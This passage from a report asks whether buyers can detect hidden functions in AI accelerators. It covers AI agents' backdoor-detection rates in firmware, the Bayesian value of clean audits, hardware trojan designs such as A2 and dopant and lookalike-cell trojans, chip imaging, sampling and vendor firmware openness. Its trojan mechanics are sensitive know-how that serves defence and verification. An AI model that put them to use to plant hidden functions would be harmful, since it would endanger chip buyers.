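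The models also reported nonexistent problems in clean programs 28 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between models. In the later results table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent of the backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent, while GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting found 46 per cent with no false alarms. There were only 33 tasks, so the absence of false alarms is based on a small number of clean files.

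These rates are probably too low for today's models. The best score rose from 21 per cent for a model released in March 2025 to 49 per cent for one released in February 2026, and more capable models have since replaced GPT-5.4, the newest in the table. But better models can also help vendors hide functions. After a customer claimed that AI had made disguising programs pointless, the security company Quarkslab tested agents on programs with increasingly strong disguises and concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

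AI has also become good at finding ordinary vulnerabilities, including some in the inspectors' own tools. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how an AI model read the fix for a flaw in Radare2, one of the tools Grabowski and colleagues gave their agents. The model found that the fix was incomplete and produced a working attack that could run commands on the user's computer. A vendor that knew of such a flaw could build an attack on the inspectors' computers into its firmware, so inspectors should examine the firmware on isolated machines.

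Buyers who can get readable copies of the firmware can now run a useful first search without the vendor's help. They can repeat it for every release with little staff time, and the vendor does not choose which parts they see. If an agent reports a suspicious function at a particular address, a specialist can check it directly. Such searches should discourage vendors from planting anything obvious.

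A clean result is much less informative. An agent that misses half of the fairly obvious backdoors will presumably miss more of the well-hidden ones. The agent's tools may also fail on some programs. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a web server written in Go and then gave incorrect results, though a commercial decompiler handled it well. An accelerator's unusual controllers could cause similar problems. Vendors can still help by providing source code, because language models work better on it than on binaries.

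A buyer who distrusts American chips may not want to use an American AI model to inspect their firmware, or to upload that firmware to an American company's servers. The best Chinese models in Quesma's table, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, found 25 per cent of the backdoors, about half as many as the leading American models. Newer Chinese models may have narrowed the gap.

### What a clean report is worth

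If 100 of 1,000 chip designs contained a hidden function and inspectors found half of these functions, they would miss 50. Assuming no false alarms, they would also clear the other 900 designs, so 50 of their 950 clean reports would be wrong. A clean report would therefore lower a buyer's estimate of the chance that a design contains a hidden function from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent (50/950).

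The first section's formula, h(1 − d) / (1 − hd), gives the same result, where h is the buyer's initial suspicion and d is the detection rate. If inspectors find 90 per cent of hidden functions, an inspection that finds nothing lowers suspicion from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

The table shows how much a clean report would lower a buyer's suspicion if the rates from the experiments applied to an accelerator. The last two columns show the suspicion that would remain for a buyer who started at 10 per cent and for one who started at 50 per cent.

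| Experiment | Detection rate | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, less familiar flaw (Braz and colleagues) | 21% | 8% | 44% |
| Best AI agents, binaries only (Quesma) | 49% | 5% | 34% |
| Developers, textbook flaw (Braz and colleagues) | 65% | 4% | 26% |
| Automatic checker with annotated source code | 82% | 2% | 15% |

Whether a report satisfies a buyer therefore depends on how suspicious the buyer was beforehand. A buyer who initially put the chance of a hidden function at 10 per cent might accept any of these results, but one who started at 50 per cent would still put it at one in seven after the best of these inspections.

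A buyer has to use the detection rate for functions that this vendor would hide. A vendor that knows which tools the inspectors use can try them on its own firmware before release and keep changing the hidden function until the tools no longer find it. Suppose inspectors would find 90 per cent of functions hidden by a careless vendor but only 10 per cent of those hidden by a vendor that prepared for the audit. If a buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a dishonest vendor would prepare, the overall rate is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10, or 42 per cent. At that rate, a clean report reduces a suspicion of 10 per cent only to about 6 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent if the vendor were certain to be careless.

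Buyers can also be too pessimistic about audits. In the app-store experiment, the checker caught most of the malicious apps, even though the teams that wrote them knew its design. Hiding a function from every possible method of inspection is difficult, especially if the vendor doesn't know which methods the inspectors will use.

The result covers only the version that the inspectors examined. Suppose each new firmware release has a 2 per cent chance of adding a hidden function, another invented figure. If a buyer starts with a 1.1 per cent chance of having a hidden function and installs ten releases without further inspection, that chance rises to about 19 per cent. If inspectors examine every release with a detection rate of 90 per cent and find nothing, it is about 3 per cent.

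Inspecting every release takes less work if inspectors can concentrate on what has changed. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes a tool called Lily that raises an alarm only when a program's behaviour is both new and unusual. In tests on 482 legitimate code changes across 13 programs, it wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of individual changes and 4.3 per cent of full releases. When Lily raised an alarm for any new behaviour, it wrongly flagged 58 per cent of releases, because legitimate updates also add new behaviour. A comparison with the previous version can't reveal a function that was already there, so the first version still needs a full inspection.

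### How to raise the detection rate

Showing inspectors everything is probably the simplest improvement. If a third of the firmware is off limits, a dishonest vendor would hide functions there, and even perfect inspectors would miss them. Even if the vendor were equally likely to put hidden functions anywhere, perfect inspectors could find only two thirds of them.

It also helps if the buyer chooses what to inspect and makes that choice late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that sponsored the 2015 programming contest, has considered the same problem for nuclear inspectors' equipment. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* lists random selection, blind buying (where the seller does not know that the item is for inspection) and reverse engineering as ways to increase confidence in hardware. A chip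 buyer could get some accelerators through ordinary dealers and take the firmware from those, so that the vendor could not prepare a special version.

Reviewers need time to understand what a piece of code is for before they can tell that part of it doesn't belong. They also need to know what they are looking for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most developers did not immediately mention security as a focus when reviewing code. An audit for hidden functions should therefore be a separate job, not an extra task for people checking whether the product works.

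Several independent teams are more likely than one to find a hidden function, but the gain is limited because teams tend to miss the same things. If each of three teams has a 50 per cent chance of finding a function, and their chances are unrelated, at least one will find it 87.5 per cent of the time. If instead half of all hidden functions are easy and each team finds those 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard and each team finds those 10 per cent of the time, each team's average is still 50 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 64 per cent. Teams with different methods would do better than three that run the same AI model with the same tools. Ideally, one would read the source code, another would examine the binary, and a third would attack a working chip.

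Simpler code leaves fewer places to hide something, but Åkesson needed only 66 lines. The choice of language could also help. His trick depends on C allowing two files to use different types for the same number, and a language that checked types across files would have rejected the program. A vendor could write the most sensitive parts of its firmware in such a language and keep them separate from the rest. Inspectors would then have less code to study closely, and the vendor could no longer pass off some kinds of deliberate bug as accidents.

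## Can anyone check that the silicon matches the design?

Inspectors could read every line of an accelerator's firmware and still miss a hidden function in the chip's circuits. Firmware is a list of instructions, and the circuits determine what each instruction does. If someone rewires the part of the chip that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, the firmware and its hash don't change. Attestation won't reveal the change either, because the altered chip produces the attestation.

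### From design code to chip

Engineers describe a chip in design code, which resembles a computer program. Software turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a file of the shapes to print in each layer of the chip. A factory called a foundry makes stencils, known as masks, from the layout and uses them to print the shapes on silicon. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes who normally controls these stages.

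| Stage | Who has the files | How a trojan could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | The vendor, and suppliers of ready-made blocks | An employee or supplier writes it into the design |
| Netlist and layout | The vendor or a contractor | Someone adds gates, or doctored design software does |
| Manufacture | The foundry, which needs only the layout | Someone alters the layout, the masks or the process |
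| Packaging | The vendor, the foundry or a specialist firm | Someone puts a different chip in the package |

Substitution at the last stage does happen, though usually for money. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) recalls dissolving the plastic of memory cards sold as the same product under one brand and finding many different chips inside.

Research on hardware trojans mostly concerns tampering at the foundry, because most chip designers send their layouts to another company's factory, often abroad. The studies therefore tend to assume that the vendor's design is free of trojans. A buyer who distrusts the vendor can't assume that, because if the vendor put a trojan in the design code, the finished chip will still match its layout.

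This buyer would need inspectors to read the design code, then check that the netlist, the layout and the chip follow from it. Checking the layout against the netlist is the easiest step, because chip designers already use software that turns a layout back into a netlist to catch their own mistakes, and inspectors could run the same check. But the vendor would have to show them the complete design, which is probably its most valuable secret. The inspectors could also miss a trojan in the design code, just as reviewers miss flaws in programs.

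### Two trojans that are hard to see

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues proposed a trojan that changes only the dopants in a few transistors. This can fix a gate's input permanently at 0 or 1 without adding or moving any gates or wires. They tried it on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors and on an encryption circuit, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so someone who makes the numbers more predictable can guess the keys.

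The team expected the change to escape even detailed optical inspection. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope or an ion beam can tell the dopants apart. That work used a chip made for the purpose, and doing the same across a whole processor would be expensive. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that examining the dopants as well costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring. A dopant trojan can only alter existing gates, so it is hard for an attacker to give it a complicated trigger, and ordinary testing is more likely to expose it.

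Yang and colleagues built A2, a trojan with a much better trigger. It taps a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1 in normal use. Each switch adds a little charge to a capacitor, a component that stores charge, and the charge leaks away if the switching stops. An attacker triggers the trojan by running a program that switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold. The trojan then changes the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor.

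The charge arrives through a second, smaller capacitor. If the small one has capacitance c, the large one C, and the supply voltage is V, each switch raises the large capacitor's voltage v by c(V − v) / (c + C). Suppose C is nine times c and V is 1 volt. Ignoring leakage, each switch closes a tenth of the gap between v and V, so v goes from 0 to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 volts, and passes half a volt on the seventh switch. In the manufactured chips, the trigger needed about 7 to 14 switches on average, depending on its design and the switching speed.

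The attack worked on all 10 chips the researchers tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary programs never set it off. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres. A purely digital version would have needed 91 standard cells, the ready-made groups of transistors used to build most digital circuits. In simulation, A2 used at most half a microwatt, while the whole processor used at least 16 milliwatts when running a program, so measuring a chip's power consumption would probably not reveal the attack.

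A2 showed that a tiny circuit added after the design was finished can give an attacker control of a working processor. But Yang and colleagues inserted the circuit into a small open-source processor whose signals they could identify by name. A foundry employee would have to work out from the layout which wires to use, which the researchers thought possible but did not try. They also argued, without testing it, that inspectors with a microscope would struggle to find one extra gate among 100,000. Someone must also run the trigger program, which would be easier on accelerators that a cloud company rents to strangers than on a ministry's own machines.

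### Comparing a chip with its layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues, tested inspectors who used a microscope to compare four chips with their layouts. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips. One researcher, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips. He could not alter them after manufacture, so he secretly altered the layouts, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout.

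The others ground and etched each chip down to its lowest layers and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. They lined the pictures up with the layout and used software to compare the two cell by cell, without knowing what Moos had changed or where. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 changes. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, out of more than 1.5 million.

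All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the team failed to detect half of the six cells that Moos had replaced with similar-looking ones. Steffen Becker, another member of the team, told COMPAMED, a trade fair, that they had found every added cell, which he considered the most likely form of trojan.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures with a new method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). Under the microscope, each cell shows a pattern of bright dots where vertical connections meet the transistors. The new method averages 50 examples of each cell type to get its typical pattern, then checks whether any individual cell fits another type better than the one given in the layout. The table compares how well both methods did on the replaced cells.

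| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms | Found in 2026 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Moos did not choose the replacements that are hardest to detect. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions but identical dot patterns, with one pair in the 90-nanometre cell library, one in the 40-nanometre library and five in the 28-nanometre library. In most pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. They swapped two cells in the 28-nanometre design of a small processor, which made it treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered design. The trojan has no trigger, so a test that tried to break the processor's rules would expose it, but comparing pictures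 of this kind with the layout would not.

A designer who wants the chip to be inspectable can avoid the lookalike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A buyer can't make this change to a finished chip, though a large customer could ask for it in the next one. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to be more common in newer generations, although their evidence included only one library as fine as 28 nanometres.

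Current accelerators have much finer features and are much larger. The area inspected on one of the Bochum chips was about two square millimetres, according to innovations report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Advanced chips can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors take up about 800 square millimetres, 400 times the area inspected on the Bochum chip.

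The number of false alarms would grow too. At the 2023 rate, an accelerator with a billion standard cells, which is probably a low guess, would produce about 330,000. A person who spent one minute on each would need 5,500 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. Examining a second sample should help, because a change in the masks would appear in both samples, while dust is unlikely to fall in the same place twice.

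The package also contains chips other than the main processor. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have two large processor chips side by side, surrounded by stacks of memory chips. Each stack usually sits on a base chip, which has its own circuits and carries the stack's data. A package with eight stacks, each with eight memory chips and a base chip, would add 72 chips to the inspection. The memory chips are easier to compare because their circuits are repetitive, but other companies make them, and the accelerator's vendor may not have their layouts.

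### Looking inside without cutting

Unlike electron microscopy, X-rays and infrared light can leave a chip intact, but neither can yet check every gate of a large accelerator.

| Method | Finest detail | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Individual cells and transistors | Destroys the chip |
| X-rays from a particle accelerator | 4 nanometres | Covers tiny volumes |
| Laboratory X-rays | Roughly 100 to 600 nanometres | Too coarse for single transistors |
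| Infrared camera | About 1 micrometre | Shows only blocks of circuitry |

The best X-ray images come from the Swiss Light Source, a building-sized research machine. In 2024, researchers there made a 3D image of part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip, detailed enough to show its transistors and wires. Collecting the data took 40 hours but could in theory take one, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*.

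The method recorded about 14,000 points per second, each representing a cube 4 nanometres wide. Scanning only the bottom micrometre of an 800-square-millimetre chip at that rate would take about 28,000 years. A method 40 times faster would still take 700 years. Inspectors could still scan a small, important area, such as the root of trust, if they knew where it was.

Laboratory machines are easier to get access to but have much lower resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) cites experimental tools that resolve 300 to 600 nanometres, and others that reach 100 to 150 nanometres after more destructive sample preparation. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) shows a scan of an actual accelerator, Nvidia's older P100, at 0.7 micrometres. The scan could not separate the fine layers of wiring in the package. A scan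 at that resolution might reveal an extra chip, but it could not reveal an extra gate.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware engineer, inspects chips with cheap equipment that cannot resolve the smallest details. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths just above 1,000 nanometres. Huang removes the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, shines infrared lamps on the back of a chip and photographs the light that the lowest metal layer reflects. The chip can stay on its circuit board, so the owner can inspect the exact chip that will go into service.

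In one of Huang's pictures, each pixel is 1.67 micrometres wide. On a chip as dense as the H100, that pixel would contain about 280 transistors. Infrared imaging can therefore show how many blocks of memory a chip has and roughly how large they are, but not individual gates. On his website, bunnie studios, Huang explains that it can rule out extra memory blocks, where an attacker could store malicious code that software would have almost no chance of finding.

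To catch smaller changes, Huang would combine the pictures with a self-test built into the chip. A trojan would have to fake the right answers, and he suggests designing the test so that faking them takes enough extra circuitry to show up in infrared. The vendor would have to be willing to build in the test and, ideally, to publish the design. On an accelerator, the buyer would also have to remove the cooler and any lid. Metal reflects the infrared light, so the camera would probably capture little of a memory stack below its top chip.

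### How many chips to destroy

Electron microscopy destroys the chips it examines, so a buyer who relies on it has to judge a shipment from a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips contain a trojan, and the buyer examines n randomly chosen chips with a method that always detects it. All n are clean with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

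| Share of chips altered | Chips destroyed | Chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 299 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |

Destroying 299 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $9 million, not counting the microscopy. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that most organisations instead rely on quick checks that a part works, because thorough methods need special facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device.

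If the examination catches an altered chip only half the time, the buyer needs 598 samples instead of 299 for the same 95 per cent confidence. That assumes the misses are random, caused by something like a speck of dust. If the trojan consists of lookalike cells, every altered chip will pass and extra samples won't help.

A trojan in the masks appears in every chip made with them. Steffen Becker thought that checking a few randomly chosen chips could therefore rule out a trojan in a production batch with high probability. To alter one chip in 10,000, an attacker would need a separate production run or a way to swap individual chips later. This could make sense against a single important customer, but a vendor or foundry trying to affect a whole country's accelerators would probably alter all of them.

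The formula works only if the buyer chooses which chips to destroy. If the vendor supplies the samples, it can send clean ones, and the buyer has no chance of catching it however many it destroys. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with a procedure called cut-and-choose. The vendor delivers the whole order, then the buyer destroys a random selection of the chips and uses the rest. The vendor therefore doesn't know which chips will be opened when it ships them. Buying some chips anonymously from dealers is a weaker substitute, because the vendor could have tampered with only the buyer's own shipment.

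### Would a vendor bother with the circuits?

A vendor that wants to disable or spy on a customer's accelerators already has an easier way than altering the silicon, because the chips accept any firmware the vendor has signed. The vendor can write a malicious version when it needs one, send it to one customer and replace it afterwards. If someone finds the malicious code, the vendor can try to pass it off as a bug.

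A circuit change is much less convenient for the vendor, which has to plan it well before selling the chip and perhaps before knowing the target. Unless the vendor pays for separate masks, its friendly customers get the same trojan and are exposed to anyone else who discovers the trigger. The vendor also can't remove the evidence from chips it has sold, and a single discovery could ruin a whole generation of products. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) stated that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. That is some evidence that attackers prefer other methods, though few people open chips to look.

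This is a good reason for a buyer with a limited budget to start with the firmware. It is a weaker reason to ignore the circuits, because it applies only to attackers who can sign firmware. A foundry employee or a foreign intelligence agency without the signing key might prefer to change the circuits. An attacker could also combine the two methods. In the experiment Lysne cites, the purpose of the 1,341 extra gates was to let in new firmware. A similar change to an accelerator's root of trust could make it accept a second signing key, and inspectors who read all the official firmware would find nothing wrong.

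Better firmware inspection could also lead a determined vendor to hide functions in the circuits instead. For example, a buyer might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a chip contains a hidden function, and hire inspectors who find 90 per cent of those in firmware but never examine the silicon. If nine out of ten hidden functions would be in firmware, a clean report lowers the buyer's estimate to about 2 per cent. If the vendor expects the audit and would use the circuits half the time, the estimate falls only to about 6 per cent.

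Occasional physical inspection could discourage hardware trojans even if it missed many of them. Huang argues, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Bunnie's blog*, that a credible threat of being caught reduces the incentive to invest in expensive trojans. A foundry would have to take that threat seriously if buyers opened even a few chips from each batch and compared them with the vendor's layout. The vendor would have little to fear until someone outside the company could also read the design code.

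## How much of an AI accelerator's firmware is open to outsiders?

Outsiders can't read the design code of today's leading accelerators, and they can read very little of the firmware. Nvidia publishes the source code of the driver that runs on the server, but it ships the firmware inside the GPU only as signed binaries. AMD publishes more of its server software than Nvidia does, but about as little of its firmware.

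| Component | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Public | Public |
| Libraries that AI programs call | Mostly closed (CUDA) | Mostly public (ROCm) |
| Firmware that starts the GPU and manages its resources | Closed | Closed |
| Power-management firmware | Closed | Closed |
| Security-controller firmware | Closed | Closed on accelerators, partly public for some server processors |
| First boot code, fixed in the chip | Closed | Closed |
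| Software on the baseboard management controller | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |

"Closed" here means the vendor does not publish the source code. Vendors sometimes show closed code to a large customer under a nondisclosure agreement, as AMD has done with Google, but neither Nvidia nor AMD seems to advertise such access to ordinary buyers of accelerators.

### Nvidia's open driver and closed firmware

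Nvidia says it released its Linux kernel driver as open source in May 2022, starting with data-centre GPUs. The H100 can use either the open driver or an older closed one. According to Nvidia's documentation, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open driver, as does confidential computing. Nvidia has also promised to open part of Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring software.

Buyers can compile and install the open driver themselves, so they don't have to prove that Nvidia's binary matches the source. But Nvidia warns that each release of the source works only with its other driver software from the same release. A buyer who needs a security fix in that other software therefore also has to inspect and install a new kernel driver.

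Opening the driver revealed less than one might expect, because the open driver leaves much of the work to the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that manages the GPU's resources, and the GSP runs closed firmware. The main file of the closed driver takes up 44 megabytes and that of the open driver 6.3, according to the technical blog threedots.ovh, though part of the difference is firmware for other controllers that the closed file also contains.

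Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the closed GSP files for three generations of Nvidia's consumer cards come to 62 megabytes. Nouveau, an open-source driver begun outside Nvidia, can load the same files. Some of the smaller programs that start the GSP come from Nvidia's open-source repository, which therefore contains binaries as well as readable code.

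On some older GPUs, an administrator can turn off the GSP firmware with a driver setting described in Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*. The closed driver then does the firmware's work on the server. Blackwell GPUs don't allow this because they require the open driver, which requires the GSP.

Nvidia has thus moved closed code onto the GSP, where the chip's owner can see less of it. An administrator can use ordinary debugging tools to watch a program running on a server, even without its source code, but nobody outside Nvidia can easily do the same for a program on the GSP.

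The open driver still helps a buyer who worries that an accelerator might covertly report its location. An accelerator normally reaches the outside world through its server, so such a report has to pass through the server's software or another device. Reading the driver's source code rules out the driver as a route. The closed CUDA libraries are another possible route, because they run inside the customer's own programs and can use the network if those programs can, though a firewall would help there.

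### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD's kernel driver is part of the standard Linux kernel, and AMD also publishes most of ROCm, the software that AI programs use to run on its accelerators. A buyer can therefore trace data from an AI program down to the driver, which makes it harder for AMD to hide data copying in the server software.

When AMD launched its Helios rack of 72 accelerators in July 2026, it described the system as accelerated by "ROCm open software". That does not mean that all the firmware is open. According to Phoronix, Linux's collection of firmware files includes 80 megabytes of binaries for AMD GPUs, from models more than a decade old up to its Instinct accelerators. The total covers so many models that it can't be compared directly with Nvidia's 62 megabytes.

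Google has mostly rented out its accelerators, called TPUs, instead of selling them. Renters have no chip to extract firmware from and depend on what Google discloses. Huawei promised in August 2025 to open CANN, the toolkit for its Ascend accelerators, but CANN is roughly equivalent to Nvidia's CUDA and is not the firmware. Neither Google nor Huawei appears to have published the complete firmware of an accelerator.

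### The rest of the server

The baseboard management controller can bypass the driver and usually has its own network connection. OpenBMC is open-source software for this controller. Large cloud companies helped develop it, and Nvidia uses a version on some of its boards. However, a server maker can add closed parts, so a buyer cannot tell from the name alone how much of the installed software is public.

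Server makers usually ship all this software as a single signed file. An owner can check the file's signature but can't check each part separately. In a talk listed by CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose recording each software package in a public log and measuring each one on the machine. If 95 of 100 packages matched public source code that inspectors had already read, the inspectors could concentrate on the other five.

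Coreboot is open-source firmware that starts a computer's main processor. Chromebooks and some servers use it. On recent Intel and AMD processors, coreboot usually needs a closed program from the processor's maker to set up the memory and other hardware. Neither coreboot nor OpenBMC replaces any of the firmware inside the accelerator.

### Open roots of trust

Two open projects publish the circuits as well as the firmware of a root of trust. One of them, OpenTitan, is a complete security chip that Google developed with other organisations over seven years. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that the chip, made by Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Dell's Chromebook 11 was among the first, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*. Google expected to start using OpenTitan in its data centres later that year.

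Caliptra is a design that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started it in 2022. The four companies make up its technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). These American companies decide what goes into the design, though a foreign government can read everything the committee publishes.

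| Project | What it opens | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | A separate security chip and its firmware | Some Chromebooks |
| Caliptra | A security block inside a larger chip, and its firmware | ASPEED's server-management chips |
| OpenBMC | Software for the baseboard management controller | Servers from several makers |
| Coreboot | Firmware that starts the main processor | Chromebooks and some servers |

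ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a new baseboard management controller, includes Caliptra. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells a component for Caliptra designs, says that several memory makers and some networking chips also use it. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. But there seems to be no public confirmation that any accelerator Nvidia or AMD now sells contains it.

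A product that uses Caliptra may also contain a lot of closed security code. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a root of trust from the chip-design company Rambus that surrounds an unmodified Caliptra core with Rambus's own processor, memory and encryption circuits. These components handle all traffic between Caliptra and the rest of the chip.

### What an open root of trust can vouch for

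Caliptra starts with permanent code in the chip that checks the signature on a small first program, which then loads the main firmware. Each stage also hashes the next one before running it. As *Mjolnir* (2026) explains, the chip then combines these hashes with its own secret to produce new secrets for signing. Altered firmware would lead to different secrets, so it could not sign statements as the approved version.

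All of this concerns Caliptra's own firmware. In the simpler of its two configurations, another controller on the chip starts the rest of the firmware, calculates the hashes and sends them to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. If that controller's firmware is closed and its maker is dishonest, the controller can send the hash of the approved firmware while running something else. Caliptra would then produce a valid signature for firmware that isn't running, even if outsiders had read every line of Caliptra's code.

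A newer configuration leaves less room for this, because Caliptra loads the firmware of a second controller, which manages the larger chip's start-up. The chipmaker still supplies the firmware for its own chip. If Nvidia put Caliptra into an accelerator and kept the GSP firmware closed, a buyer could be more confident about which GSP firmware was running, but would know no more about whether it contained an off-switch.

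That extra confidence has some value, and Caliptra is also small enough that physical inspection looks less hopeless. The complete system has about 1.6 million logic gates, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on a Microsoft blog (Bryankel, 2025). The CHIPS Alliance specification gives an area of about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03 per cent of a chip as large as the H100. At its demonstrated speed, the X-ray method from the previous section would take less than nine years to cover an area of that size, compared with 28,000 years for the whole chip. At 40 times that speed, it would take about 80 days.

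Inspectors would also need the chipmaker's layout, which Caliptra's public files don't include.

Both projects can give the owner some control over updates. Caliptra's specification describes firmware signed by both the manufacturer and the owner, much like the buyer-controlled updates discussed earlier. Google says OpenTitan's owners can control their update schedule. But according to *Mjolnir*, OpenTitan's permanent boot code accepts the first replaceable firmware only if the chip's creator has signed it.

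### Reviews that the vendor arranges

The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, launched a review programme called S.A.F.E. in October 2023. OCP wanted to spare large customers from each reviewing the same firmware. According to OCP, the first approved reviewers were the security companies Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group.

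According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the vendor picks its reviewer from the approved list. The vendor presumably also pays for the work. OCP's approval should keep out incompetent firms, but a reviewer still has an interest in being hired again, and the buyer has no part in choosing the reviewer.

A review begins with a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and how they might get it. The reviewer then examines the firmware, and the widest scope also covers physical attacks. IOActive (2026) recommends also reading the design code of sensitive circuits, such as the root of trust. The vendor receives a confidential full report, and the reviewer signs a short one for publication.

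The short report identifies the product, the reviewer, the scope and the exact firmware by its hash, and lists flaws with severity scores. But under OCP's template, reviewers leave out any flaw the vendor fixed before the review ended. A short report that lists no flaws could follow a review that found none or one that found 20 serious ones, all fixed in time. This is fair to a vendor that repairs its mistakes, but it deprives buyers of information they could use to judge how carefully the vendor writes code.

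The hash may be the most useful part of an independent report for a buyer. If it matches the accelerator's attestation, the buyer knows that someone outside the vendor examined that firmware version. NCC Group cautions that the programme guarantees only that a reviewer followed a standard approach, not that the product is secure.

Published S.A.F.E. work includes a threat model for an SK hynix storage drive and reviews of Caliptra's firmware. AMI, a large supplier of server firmware, says the community editions of its boot firmware and management-controller software have passed. None of these covers the complete firmware of an AI accelerator, although AMD and Intel were among the programme's early participants.

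The full report on Caliptra is public too. Microsoft hired NCC Group, and two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing the permanent boot code and the two later stages of firmware. HCSEC's 39 staff do more work than that in a single day. NCC Group returned in October to check the repairs, found one new problem, and reported that the Caliptra team had fixed everything by the end of that week (NCC Group, 2023). Caliptra's firmware is small and its developers were helping, so 30 person-days may have been enough to find ordinary mistakes. It would be very little time to look for a well-hidden function in something like the GSP firmware.

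Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tried to extract secrets from finished OpenTitan chips by measuring them closely and to disrupt them with lasers. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the methods but lists no individual weaknesses. The institute did the work with Google and has joined the OpenTitan coalition, so it is not a disinterested outsider. But the test tools are public, and another laboratory could buy a chip and repeat the experiments.

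### What Google could see

Google rents out computers with AMD and Intel processors and promises some customers that even Google can't read their data. That promise depends on firmware that Google did not write, so Google had a commercial reason to check it. Google was also a large enough customer to persuade both companies to help.

In 2022 Google's security teams published a review of the AMD Secure Processor, a small controller inside AMD's server processors that handles encryption keys and other security functions. AMD gave them access to its source code, and they found 19 security problems, which AMD fixed. A similar review of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a customer's virtual machine from the owner of the server, took nine months. The teams considered 81 possible ways to attack it and confirmed 10 security problems, and Intel made five further changes as a precaution.

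These are good results for a customer who wants fewer vulnerabilities, but they did not establish that either product was secure. Gu and colleagues cite ten later studies that found further flaws in AMD's and Intel's systems, though some of those flaws were outside what Google had reviewed.

In August 2023 AMD published the previously secret source code of the firmware that runs confidential computing on its fourth-generation EPYC server processors. Owners can't run a modified version, because the processor accepts only firmware signed by AMD. A distrustful owner would have to reproduce AMD's binary from the source code before relying on that code. Still, AMD evidently thought the benefits of publishing this component outweighed the risk of helping competitors or attackers, which weakens the argument that publishing security firmware is too risky for a chip company.

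### What the academics could not see

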